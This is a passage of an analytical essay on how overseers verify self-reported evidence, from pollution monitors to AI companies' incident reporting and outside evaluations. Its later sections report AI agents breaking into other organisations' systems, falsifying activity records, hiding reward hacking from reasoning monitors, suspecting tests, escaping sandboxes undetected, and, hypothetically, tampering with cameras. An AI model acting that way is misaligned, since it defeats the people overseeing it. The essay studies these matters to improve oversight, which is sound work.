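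Other ground monitors can provide a more direct comparison. In *Evidence of air quality data misreporting in China*, Turiel and Kaufmann compared hourly readings from government and US embassy monitors in five Chinese cities between 2015 and 2017. Their findings suggest that misreporting continued after automation.

Remote sensing is especially useful for methane, an invisible greenhouse gas that leaks from oil and gas equipment. Companies have often estimated their leaks by counting pieces of equipment and multiplying by a standard rate, which can miss large leaks from faulty equipment. Methane absorbs certain wavelengths of infrared light, so aircraft and satellites can detect large plumes without the operator's permission. In 2018 Ramón Alvarez and colleagues estimated methane emissions from the American oil and gas industry using measurements at facilities, checked against aircraft surveys.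 Their estimate was about 60% higher than the government's official figure. An honest company using a poor method would also report too little, so the difference does not show that companies lied.

Clouds, wind and the small size of many leaks limit what satellites can detect, and operators can often predict when a satellite will pass over. Detection also achieves little if nobody acts on it. In 2024 the United Nations Environment Programme reported that governments or companies had responded substantively to only about 1% of its satellite alerts about large methane leaks.

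### Whistleblowers

Satellites can reveal a discrepancy, but an insider can explain who caused it and how. Insiders disclosed the cheating at both Berkshire and Volkswagen.

A falsification becomes riskier as it involves more people. If each person who knows about it has a 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, and they decide independently, the chance that at least one of them reports it that year is about 10% with two people and about 40% with ten. Managers can lower this risk by telling fewer people or by threatening to dismiss anyone who talks.

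Overseers can use legal protection and rewards to encourage employees to report wrongdoing. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies and found that employees exposed more of them than auditors or the securities regulator did. In health care, where whistleblowers can often claim a share of the money the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the cases, compared with 14% in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the rewards may not explain all of the difference. Rewards can also attract weak or false claims, which take time to investigate.

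### When the new measure becomes a target

Campbell's law applies even to independent measures whose readings nobody can alter. After China automated its air pollution monitors, local governments concentrated on cleaning the air around them. *Achieving Air Pollution Control Targets with Technology-Aided Monitoring* found that this reduced pollution near the monitors by 3.2%. HKUST's *Public Policy Bulletin* (2025) reports that the effect on cities as a whole was small and statistically insignificant. The readings were accurate but had become a worse guide to the air elsewhere. The bulletin recommends adding satellite data and mobile monitors, which would make it harder to improve the readings by cleaning only the air near fixed monitors.

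An overseer can also make its measurements harder to anticipate. Suppose a plant saves $1,000 for each day it leaves its pollution controls off. If an inspector comes every sixth day, the plant can run the controls only on that day and save $5,000 between visits. If the inspector instead comes at random, with a one-in-six chance each day, the plant has to decide without knowing whether it will be inspected. A fine of at least $6,000 would then make it worthwhile to run the controls every day. With a smaller fine, the plant would save more on average by leaving them off and sometimes paying, so random inspections still need an adequate penalty.

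Choosing an indicator at random can also protect work that a single indicator would crowd out. The teacher who received a bonus for arithmetic scores moved all their hours to arithmetic drill. Suppose the school adds a test on reasoning and flips a coin at the end of the year to decide which test determines the bonus. An hour spent on either subject is now worth the same on average, so the teacher gains nothing by neglecting reasoning. A teacher who dislikes uncertainty will divide the time equally, because the bonus will then be the same whichever test the coin selects.

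If the overseer rotates measures in a fixed order, the teacher can prepare for whichever test comes next. The overseer therefore has to keep the choice of measure secret until the work is done. It can publish the full list of possible measures beforehand and draw from it in public afterwards, which is fairer than secret criteria and makes it harder for an official to favour anyone.

These methods have drawbacks. A school that changes its test each year will find it harder to compare results over time, and it still has to design a good test of reasoning. A random draw can't include work that nobody can measure, so people will still have a reason to neglect that work.

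## AI companies as the source of evidence about their own systems

In Gujarat, engineers could check an auditor's reading by returning to the same chimney a couple of weeks later. Outsiders can rarely check an AI company's safety evidence this way. They can test released models, but the company holds its unreleased models, its training data and the logs of its AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Most of what regulators and the public know about the dangers of advanced AI therefore comes from the companies that build it.

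### Who produces the evidence

When a developer releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing its tests and their results. Some developers also publish risk reports, in which they argue that their models, including those used only internally, are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covers misalignment, meaning AI behaviour that conflicts with what the developer intends. It makes eight claims, including that the company's models are unlikely to be good at acting covertly. Anthropic chose these claims, held the data behind them, paid for the work and decided what to remove from the public version.

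Anthropic also disclosed unfavourable facts in the report. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses several in *Anthropic Risk Report*, including that the company had directly trained a model on misaligned behaviour during a production run, and that agents with access to sensitive resources had once run without monitoring. Such admissions make a report more credible, but readers don't know what other evidence the company has, so they can't tell whether its silence on a subject means bad news.

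Developers send incident notices to a regulator when something has gone wrong. The law defines which events count as incidents, but the developer has to discover the event, recognise that it counts and describe it.

Outside evaluators choose their own methods and write their own conclusions, but they usually work with data the company supplies, on terms it has agreed to. The best-known is METR, a non-profit that measures the abilities and risks of the most advanced AI models. Its standard policy is to take no payment from companies for these assessments, though it accepts free use of their models.

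### What the law requires

California passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, in 2025. According to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), lawmakers know too little about AI risks to write detailed rules, so the law lets companies design their own safety practices and makes them disclose the evidence behind those practices. Government bodies can then check what the companies say. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first outlined this approach.

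Under SB 53, as METR summarises it, developers have to report four kinds of critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services:

- A loss of control that causes death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk that materialises.
- Unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that define it, that leads to death or injury.
- A model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls.

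The developer must report the incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Large developers must also send the office summaries, normally every quarter, of how they assess catastrophic risk from their internal use of AI.

New York and Illinois have since adopted similar frameworks. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that New York's law, the RAISE Act, sets a single deadline of 72 hours and, unlike most such frameworks, does not protect whistleblowers. This gap is serious because insiders exposed the cheating at both Berkshire and Volkswagen.

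California has so far made more progress on the "trust" half of its design than on the "verify" half. Singer and colleagues write that the state still needs to strengthen its capacity to evaluate AI systems and to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

The Next Web reported in August 2026 that the AI Act now lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose AI models itself and restrict their access to the European market. It can also fine their providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A regulator that runs its own tests chooses what to test and sees the raw results, which it can't do by requiring companies to report. But testing a finished model reveals little about what happened during its training or how the company used it internally.

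### Incidents that nobody has to report

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Californian officials said the breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara of the research organisation GovAI, uses the case to show what current rules miss. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation or make developers routinely share what they learn with the rest of the industry.

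GovAI recommends that the duty to report also cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, testing and internal use. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) defines near misses as events that could have caused harm but did not, and notes that there was not yet an agreed definition of an AI "incident".

Near misses are useful partly because they are more common than injuries. Suppose that agents escape from test environments 600 times a year across the industry, and that one escape in 200 injures somebody. A regulator that hears only about injuries receives about three reports a year. If companies halve the number of escapes, it receives one or two, a drop that could easily be luck. A regulator that hears about every escape sees the number fall from 600 to 300 and can be confident that something has improved.

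Counting near misses can make careful companies seem more dangerous, because a company that searches its logs thoroughly will report more of them than one that hardly looks. GovAI therefore suggests piloting a safe harbour, which would protect companies that report early and candidly. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a proposal to make reporting compulsory for the most serious events, such as deaths, and voluntary for near misses. Voluntary reporting would also encourage candour, but companies could again choose which near misses to disclose.

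Companies can also fail to notice an incident that their own systems caused. Forlini (2026) describes one case in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, and OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a worried customer. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were the attackers until 20 July.

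A deadline that starts when a developer discovers an incident gives the developer no reason to look for incidents. A duty to disclose test results without a duty to test has the same weakness. GovAI would require developers to preserve certain data and make it easier to trace an agent to its owner, which would help investigators once somebody has reported an incident. A duty to search the logs regularly would make such reports more likely.

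### The incident that Anthropic's first search missed

OpenAI's admission prompted Anthropic to scan about 141,000 of its own transcripts, which record what a model wrote and did during a task. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports three incidents in which its Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests.

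Anthropic's later alignment assessment of the incidents explains that this scan was incomplete because the AI agents that ran the search missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff found the transcripts in August because they were gathering records to share with METR, an outside organization. The transcripts revealed a fourth incident, from January, which the company had not noticed for about seven months.

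Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious.

The search found all four known incidents, which is encouraging, but a search that caught only 70% of incidents would still find all four about a quarter of the time. Outsiders could measure the miss rate more precisely by planting, say, 100 realistic fake incidents in the logs and counting how many the search finds.

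Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because a misconfiguration had connected the tests to the internet and Claude had written that it believed everything was a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that Claude had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and been reckless. Anthropic wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude wrote.

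By then the first explanation had reached lawmakers. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes criticism from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin, who pointed out that Anthropic had written to Congress blaming the misconfiguration "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". The company later retreated from the letter, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, agreed that it could have handled the matter better. Outsiders could not have corrected the letter at the time because only Anthropic and its evaluation partners had the records. The company has since published the transcript of the incident that worried it most and given METR access to the others for at least eight weeks.

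### Six days at OpenAI

OpenAI asked two AI safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to investigate how its agents had behaved in the Hugging Face breach. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

Three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days, though OpenAI had planned for two. It invited them back for two more days after they asked how it had compiled the data, and for another two after they pointed out that the data were incomplete. OpenAI limited the investigation to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents during training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. The company's own investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat were also out of scope.

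OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts, including the models' chains of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. Each investigator would have had to read about 72 very long transcripts a day to cover them all, so they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. The investigators took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

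OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the work. METR's private report to the company quoted more than 100 passages from chains of thought, and OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version. The investigators paraphrased others, and changed the structure, emphasis and tone in places after comments from OpenAI. METR states that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else that was important to METR's conclusions.

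In a footnote, the investigators write that they knew their work might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their substantive conclusions. Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, METR didn't depend on a fee, but its dependence on OpenAI and its competitors for future access was enough to influence how it wrote.

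METR called the exercise an excellent precedent, and there is a good case for that view. OpenAI had no legal duty to give outside investigators access. It supplied more data each time they found a gap, and answered their questions while its own investigation was still under way. The investigators' report ran to 91 pages, compared with 37 for OpenAI's own. Forlini notes that OpenAI's report left out the prompt its researchers had given the agents and was less technical than Hugging Face's analysis, which included lines of code. Hugging Face had its own logs, so the public had a source about the attack itself that OpenAI did not control.

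Critics replied that OpenAI had set very restrictive terms and then taken credit for an independent investigation. One critic wanted outside investigators to have the kind of access and editorial freedom that the US National Transportation Safety Board has after a plane crash, and wanted companies that refuse to be legally required to submit.

METR had asked for much more in July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behaviour. It expected a full investigation to take weeks or months. The work at OpenAI could show what the agents had done over a few days in July, but not how their training had produced the behaviour, because the incidents during training were out of scope.

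### What METR concluded about Anthropic

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports show how much a conclusion can depend on evidence that the public doesn't see. In March 2026, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned actions by Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but not negligible, though it found several of Anthropic's supporting claims weak. METR said it would have been less confident if the public had not already been using the model for weeks without a major incident. That evidence came from outside the company and doesn't exist for models that a company uses only internally.

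Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the August report for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July. They based this mainly on the limits of its models' abilities, not on its safeguards or training methods, so the reassurance will weaken as the models improve. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

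They had read the internal version, which contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public one. Those examples made them think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anyone who read only the published report would therefore have formed too favourable a view of the monitoring, even if every sentence in the report was true.

A separate METR team studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the team again agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. In the accompanying study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative,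 saying that it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its overall conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

In October Anthropic announced a closer arrangement. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has access similar to an employee's. Dmytro Syzov (2026), in an article for the Ukrainian site InternetUA, adds that the team has six members, who use company laptops, offices and internal tools. The terms of METR's work have varied a good deal:

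| METR's work | Evidence it could use | Company's power over the published text |
|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach, August | Transcripts, messages and staff interviews, for dates set by OpenAI | Could redact non-public information |
| Review of misalignment risk, October | Anthropic's internal report only | Could veto or redact, but did neither |
| Study of research acceleration, November | Extensive non-public data | Could redact non-public information, and removed most of the most informative evidence |
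| Team embedded at Anthropic, from October | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff can see | No veto; can redact only in narrow categories set in advance |

Under the embedded team's terms, METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. This gives readers some protection, because a company that claimed confidentiality to hide an embarrassing fact would risk a public objection. How much protection it gives depends on how willing METR is to object.

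### How independent the evaluators are

The blogger SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that rules like those for accountants would force METR to withdraw from assessing Anthropic. Gyges also considers METR too small for the job, and points out that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants METR.

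Anthropic says evaluators should be expert and independent, which rules out holding its shares or depending on it financially. METR seems to be financially independent. It announced in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models is unlikely to have influenced it much.

Gyges's point about revocable authority is harder to answer. Amodei and Anthropic have compared embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks. But a bank cannot remove its examiners, whereas Anthropic gave METR access voluntarily, as Twitter and Facebook once did for academics, and could withdraw it.

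METR's published conclusions are some evidence against capture. An evaluator that mainly wanted to please Anthropic would probably not have called the company's report far from adequate, or suggested that its models had passed a warning threshold. It is harder to know whether METR has underestimated the overall risk. Catastrophes, unlike bond defaults, are too rare to reveal a bias, so an evaluator that estimated a 2% risk at 0.5% would probably never find out.

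Friendships are also hard to avoid in a small field where the same people move between companies, evaluators and government. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined the Californian office that receives incident reports. Excluding everyone with such ties would exclude much of the field's expertise.

A public body could instead assign and pay evaluators, as in the Gujarat experiment, so that they have less reason to worry about whether a company will invite them back. This would require enough qualified evaluators and a law obliging companies to admit whoever is assigned.

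### Publishing evidence or checking claims

Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face breach, thinks much of the debate about audits is premature. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' safety claims are too vague to verify, and that there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. It concludes that investigators should focus on producing new evidence and publishing as much of it as possible.

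An auditor can verify, for example, that a company's monitoring caught 90 of 100 planted attempts at sabotage, but not that a risk is "low". Once the figure is verified, readers can argue about whether 90 is enough.

Cotra expects three benefits from publication. Companies would learn about one another's safety methods in enough detail to try them. Scientists who don't profit from faster development could join the discussion about standards. And outsiders could judge the evaluators, since a company could not easily hire a friendly evaluator if everyone could see how that evaluator had reached its conclusions. This last benefit partly answers Gyges, because an evaluator's friendships would matter less.

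Private exchange between companies is a weak substitute. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that scores AI companies on safety, describes an agreement by Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities. The institute found it unclear how the companies use the agreement in detail. Cotra writes that companies have found it very difficult to share evidence privately with each other.

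Anthropic objects that some safety information would help criminals and some is commercially sensitive, such as details of its computing power and training. Both objections are reasonable, but they are stronger for some subjects than for others. A study of how AI speeds up a company's research will almost inevitably show competitors how to speed up their own. A count of how often a monitoring system failed usually reveals much less, so an overseer should be more suspicious when a company redacts it.

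Giving outsiders confidential access also creates a security risk. METR reported that in 2026 attackers stole one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, although it believes they reached nothing sensitive. An evaluator with employee-like access to several developers would be an attractive target.

A government inspector could see the confidential evidence without publishing it. That would solve much of the trade-secret problem, but the public would have to trust the inspector's judgment, which Cotra wants to avoid. Overseers could let inspectors see everything but require them to publish a list of what they relied on, with a reason for each redaction. METR's November table is a partial model for this.

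Cotra's argument is also weaker for simple factual claims, which auditors could check now. They could establish whether a company searched all of its logs, whether its monitoring was switched on, and whether a redacted passage contains a trade secret. These checks don't require a settled science of AI risk, and the incident that Anthropic missed in January shows that they can find problems.

So far companies have mostly agreed to outside checks through voluntary promises. In 2026 several signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with external auditors or evaluators. Congress is considering a binding alternative, the FRONTIER Act, which covers transparency, independent evaluation and the reporting of serious incidents. RadarFirst, which sells incident-management software, describes it as a bipartisan bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori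 Trahan.

The bill would also override state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, including those of California, New York and Illinois. One version had no clause to restore the state laws if a court struck down the federal duties, so companies could be left with no legal duty in the United States to report the incidents that SB 53 now covers.

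## When AI systems produce the records and reports

AI systems already produce some of the evidence about AI companies. Anthropic used AI agents to look for incidents in its transcripts, and the agents missed some. METR's investigators at OpenAI left much of their reading to AI agents that they described as often unreliable. If AI systems come to run factories, hospitals and government offices, they will probably write the logs, accounts and statistics that overseers use to judge that work.

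The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in *What failure looks like* (2019) that people could lose control of their institutions this way without ever agreeing that something had gone wrong. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, reach a similar conclusion but put more weight on economic competition. Taken together, their argument has four premises:

1. AI systems do most of the work.
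2. AI systems also report on the work.
3. Training and competition favour reports that look good.
4. People lose the means of noticing when the reports mislead them.

### Which premises have evidence

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) point out in *Who Can Say No?* that AI does a growing share of the work of building AI. In the economy as a whole, AI taking over human work is still a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose out to firms that don't, because AI systems work without rest and are cheap to copy. But they also note that workers' share of American GDP has stayed at around 60% for over a century, through many earlier waves of automation. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticizes such scenarios for taking uninterrupted progress in AI for granted.

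AI agents already report on other AI agents. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that developers typically have one agent review another's actions and written reasoning. Kulveit and colleagues think the same could happen in government, where officials' AI systems might make decisions too complex for people to review, and any review might then depend on more AI.

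The third premise extends Campbell's law. Christiano contrasts preventing crime with reducing reported crime. Reported crime is easier to measure, but police can also reduce it by discouraging complaints. Machine learning widens the gap between the two goals because it can try far more strategies than people can.

Suppose each strategy changes actual crime by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and independently changes how much crime people report by a normally distributed amount with a standard deviation of 3 points. If a police force tries ten strategies and keeps the one with the lowest reported crime, reported crime will fall by about 5 points on average and actual crime by about half a point. If software tries 1,000 strategies, reported crime will fall by about 10 points and actual crime by about 1. The larger search reduces actual crime further,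 but it also doubles the amount by which the figures overstate the improvement.

The fourth premise has the least evidence. In Christiano's fictional *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021), an automated factory colludes with its auditors to produce an excellent quarterly report with no revenue behind it. People respond sensibly by penalising AI systems whenever a fraud comes to light, auditing the auditors and installing more cameras, and this works for a long time. But machines also build the new sensors, and eventually people can't tell whether a factory makes widgets or weapons without asking another AI system. The story shows that the premise is coherent but doesn't show that it is likely, and Christiano wrote that the story's outcome was worse than he expected.

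In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Christiano argued that most routes to corrupted sensors would pass through stages with hints of corruption that a weaker AI could recognise. He thought this defence would eventually fail, but quite late. Carl Shulman doubted that society would stay partway to that failure for long. He expected people with fairly trustworthy AI to use it to make better AI and reverse much of the damage, and people who had lost the power to do so to lose nearly all control.

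### Accurate figures that no longer measure welfare

Kulveit and colleagues warn that an economy run by AI could thrive "by traditional metrics" while serving people less and less, even if none of the reports were false.

Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of US GDP. Suppose an economy produces 100 units and households consume 70 of them. AI then takes over most work, and production rises to 300, but most of the new output goes into data centres and machines, and household consumption falls to 60. GDP has tripled while households are 14% worse off, even though the statistics office has measured everything correctly. GDP was a useful guide to living standards only while firms needed people as workers and customers. This is the problem Lucas identified, that a relationship estimated under one set of conditions fails under another.

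In this example, an overseer would only have to look at household consumption instead. Measuring how far people still control their institutions is harder, because there is no outside reference point. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make and the amount those systems spend without supervision. But firms would have to supply both figures, and their AI systems might compile them.

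### A diamond and a camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) examine what happens when people train an AI system on what a sensor shows. In their example, the system controls the equipment in a vault that holds a diamond, and the owner watches through a camera. The system predicts what the camera would show after each possible sequence of actions. People rate the predicted videos, and the system carries out the actions whose video gets the best rating.

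Suppose an AI system is trained to guard a diamond, and people rate its plans by watching video from a camera. One plan keeps thieves out. Another lets them take the diamond and tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond on the pedestal. Both plans get the top rating because the videos look the same and the actions are too complicated for people to tell the plans apart. Training on these ratings therefore rewards both plans equally, and if tampering is easier than stopping a skilled thief, the system will tend to choose tampering.

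Christiano and colleagues think it is sensible to install many independent sensors, but they don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently capable system might corrupt them all. By the 2s theorem, extra cameras guarantee the right answer only while the system controls fewer than half of all the cameras. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it.

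Developers would rather ask the system what happened. To predict the false video correctly, the system must somehow represent that the camera will stop showing the room. Developers could train an additional part of the system, which Christiano and colleagues call a reporter, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People have to supply the correct answers during training, so they can only use cases they understand.

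Two very different reporters would do equally well in those cases. A "direct translator" translates what the system has worked out into human terms. A "human simulator" predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too subtle for people to notice, which is when the owner most needs an honest answer.

Human mistakes even give the simulator an advantage. If people mislabel 20 of 1,000 training cases, the direct translator's correct answers to those 20 are marked wrong, while the simulator's answers are all marked right because it reproduces the mistakes. If a company trains an AI system to write accounts that auditors accept, the system might likewise learn to report what an auditor would believe rather than what the company sold.

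Christiano and colleagues wanted a method that works even in the worst case, so their examples show how training could produce a dishonest reporter but not how often it does. The Alignment Research Center, where they worked, has since explored several solutions. One proposal in its *ELK prize results* uses pairs of situations that look identical on camera, with the diamond safe in one and stolen in the other. It rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening, since a human simulator would give the same answer in both. The center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* suggests finding the normal reason the diamond appears on camera when no one has tampered with anything, then checking whether that reason also explains its appearance in a new case. An auditor could similarly check whether the normal reason for a firm's profits explains the profits it now reports.

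### A penalty on written reasoning

Developers read models' written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, and Google has found that this indicator can go wrong like any other. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised a model's written reasoning for reward hacking, which means getting a high score through a shortcut the developer didn't intend.

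*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of hacking in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks not mentioned in the reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If the number of hacks also rose by 26%, for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, with silent hacks rising from 11 to 46 and openly discussed ones falling from 89 to 80. An overseer who counted only the hacks mentioned in the reasoning would have seen a slight improvement while the problem got worse. One who searched for hacking terms would have seen a large improvement.

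In a comparable run without the penalty, hacking terms stayed about as frequent throughout, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. But it was a small run that did not contribute to any released model, and the results don't show that the model intended to hide anything. Training may have just made certain words rarer. At the end, the reasoning still mentioned almost two-thirds of the hacks, so reading it remained useful. Google cites the result as a reason not to penalise what models write in their reasoning.

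### Models that suspect a test

AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well people can tell what an AI system is doing from its actions, outputs and other evidence. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

*AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news summary of the research from 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing down any working. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, whereas the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes. A model that can reason this much without writing can leave more of its reasoning out of the text that a monitor reads. The summary also reports that recent models were better at omitting particular content when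 researchers told them to, though they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models omit content without being told to.

In another test, AISI asked models to escape a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what a model can reach, while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. The test used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards turned off. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the model's attempts succeeded undetected, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The model refused to try in 64% of all runs, so about 16% of runs ended in an undetected escape. The monitor caught nearly all of the escapes that required the most complicated actions.

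In one pre-release test, AISI also found that Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which checks whether a model behaves as its developer intends. This evaluation awareness weakens the test as evidence, because a model could behave well when it suspects a test and differently otherwise, as Volkswagen's cars did.

But the 96% figure doesn't show that the model behaved well *because* it suspected a test. Its implications for everyday behaviour also depend on how often the model suspects a test during real work. If a model misbehaved whenever it didn't suspect a test, it would misbehave in 4% of test cases. It would misbehave in 10% of real tasks if it suspected a test in 90% of them, but in 95% if it suspected a test in only 5%. The test result would be the same in both cases, so overseers need evidence from real use.

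AISI did find that models sometimes behave differently depending on whether someone is monitoring them. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) provide weaker evidence in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, which reports on 100 debates between copies of GPT-5.2. The variety of the agents' vocabulary rose by about 25% over a debate when the instructions said that human researchers were monitoring it, and by 22% when they named an AI auditor instead. This is a change in style and isn't evidence about the agents' honesty.

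Outside the laboratory's planned tests, agents falsified some of their own activity records during the 2026 incident that METR investigated at OpenAI. However, *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) describes a report that found the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Monitoring can therefore become harder while misbehaviour becomes rarer, but overseers rely partly on monitoring to find out how rare misbehaviour is.

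### Are firms run by AI harder to oversee?

People also falsify records, as the managers at Berkshire did, so AI systems should be compared with human staff. One difference is speed. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that companies build AI systems faster than anyone can check them, and want each laboratory to publish how long it spends on building and how long on checking.

Random sampling makes the volume of records less of an obstacle. If 1% of records are false, a random sample of 1,000 will contain about ten false ones, whether the firm has 100,000 records or 100 million. Sampling fails when the important events are rare. If one record in a million conceals a disaster, a sample of 1,000 has only a 0.1% chance of including it. Sampling also fails if the inspector can't determine whether the sampled records are true, which is Christiano's main worry.

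AI reviewers that run on the same model may make the same errors. Suppose each reviewer misses 10% of false reports. If three reviewers make independent errors, all three will miss only 0.1%. If they always make the same errors, all three will miss the same 10%, and the second and third reviewers add nothing. If half of each reviewer's misses are reports that would fool every copy of the model, at least 5% of false reports will get through, no matter how many copies the overseer adds.

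An overseer can measure how often reviewers make the same mistakes by planting false reports. If two reviewers each miss 10% of them and their errors are independent, both should miss the same report about 1% of the time. If both miss it 8% of the time, the second reviewer adds little. Human auditors also share errors, especially if they have the same training or are paid by the same party, as the auditors in Gujarat were, though no two people are as alike as two copies of one model.

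Replacing staff with AI also removes potential whistleblowers. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments have always depended on officials who can question or refuse an order. With AI doing most of the work, a fraud that once required ten people to stay silent might require only two.

In some ways, AI systems are easier to investigate than people. Software can record every action an agent takes, and investigators can rerun the same model from the same starting point with one detail changed, which they can't do with a person. The record is reliable only if separate software keeps it and the agent can't edit it, since an agent's own summary of its work is another report from the system under investigation. Outside investigators also need the company's permission, and a model may recognise a replay as a test and behave differently.

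Checking also takes less human labor. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for incidents. At one minute each, people would have needed around 4,000 working years to read them. Regulators now swamped with technical comments from companies could use AI to find the few that matter. To benefit fully, they would need a way to measure how much their AI systems miss. Preferably, those systems would come from a developer other than the company under review.

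### What a machine can prove

An overseer can verify some claims without trusting any reviewer. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. If the checker is sound, any proof it accepts is valid, whether or not the proof's author is honest, competent or human.

In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, in some cases after fixing bugs it had found. The proofs show, for example, that single-threaded test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Such work used to take experts years, and the proofs for seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years.

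A proof covers only what its statement says. A program without memory errors can still calculate the wrong pension, and a person has to read the statement to know what the proof guarantees. Social indicators have a further problem, because they describe events outside the computer. A machine can check how someone calculated a figure but not whether the original entries were true:

| Indicator | What a machine can check | What somebody still has to observe |
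|---|---|---|
| Price index | The figure follows from the recorded prices and weights | What shops really charged |
| Election result | The total matches the recorded votes | Whether voters were eligible and free to choose |
| Company accounts | The entries add up and follow the stated rules | Whether the stock in the warehouse exists |
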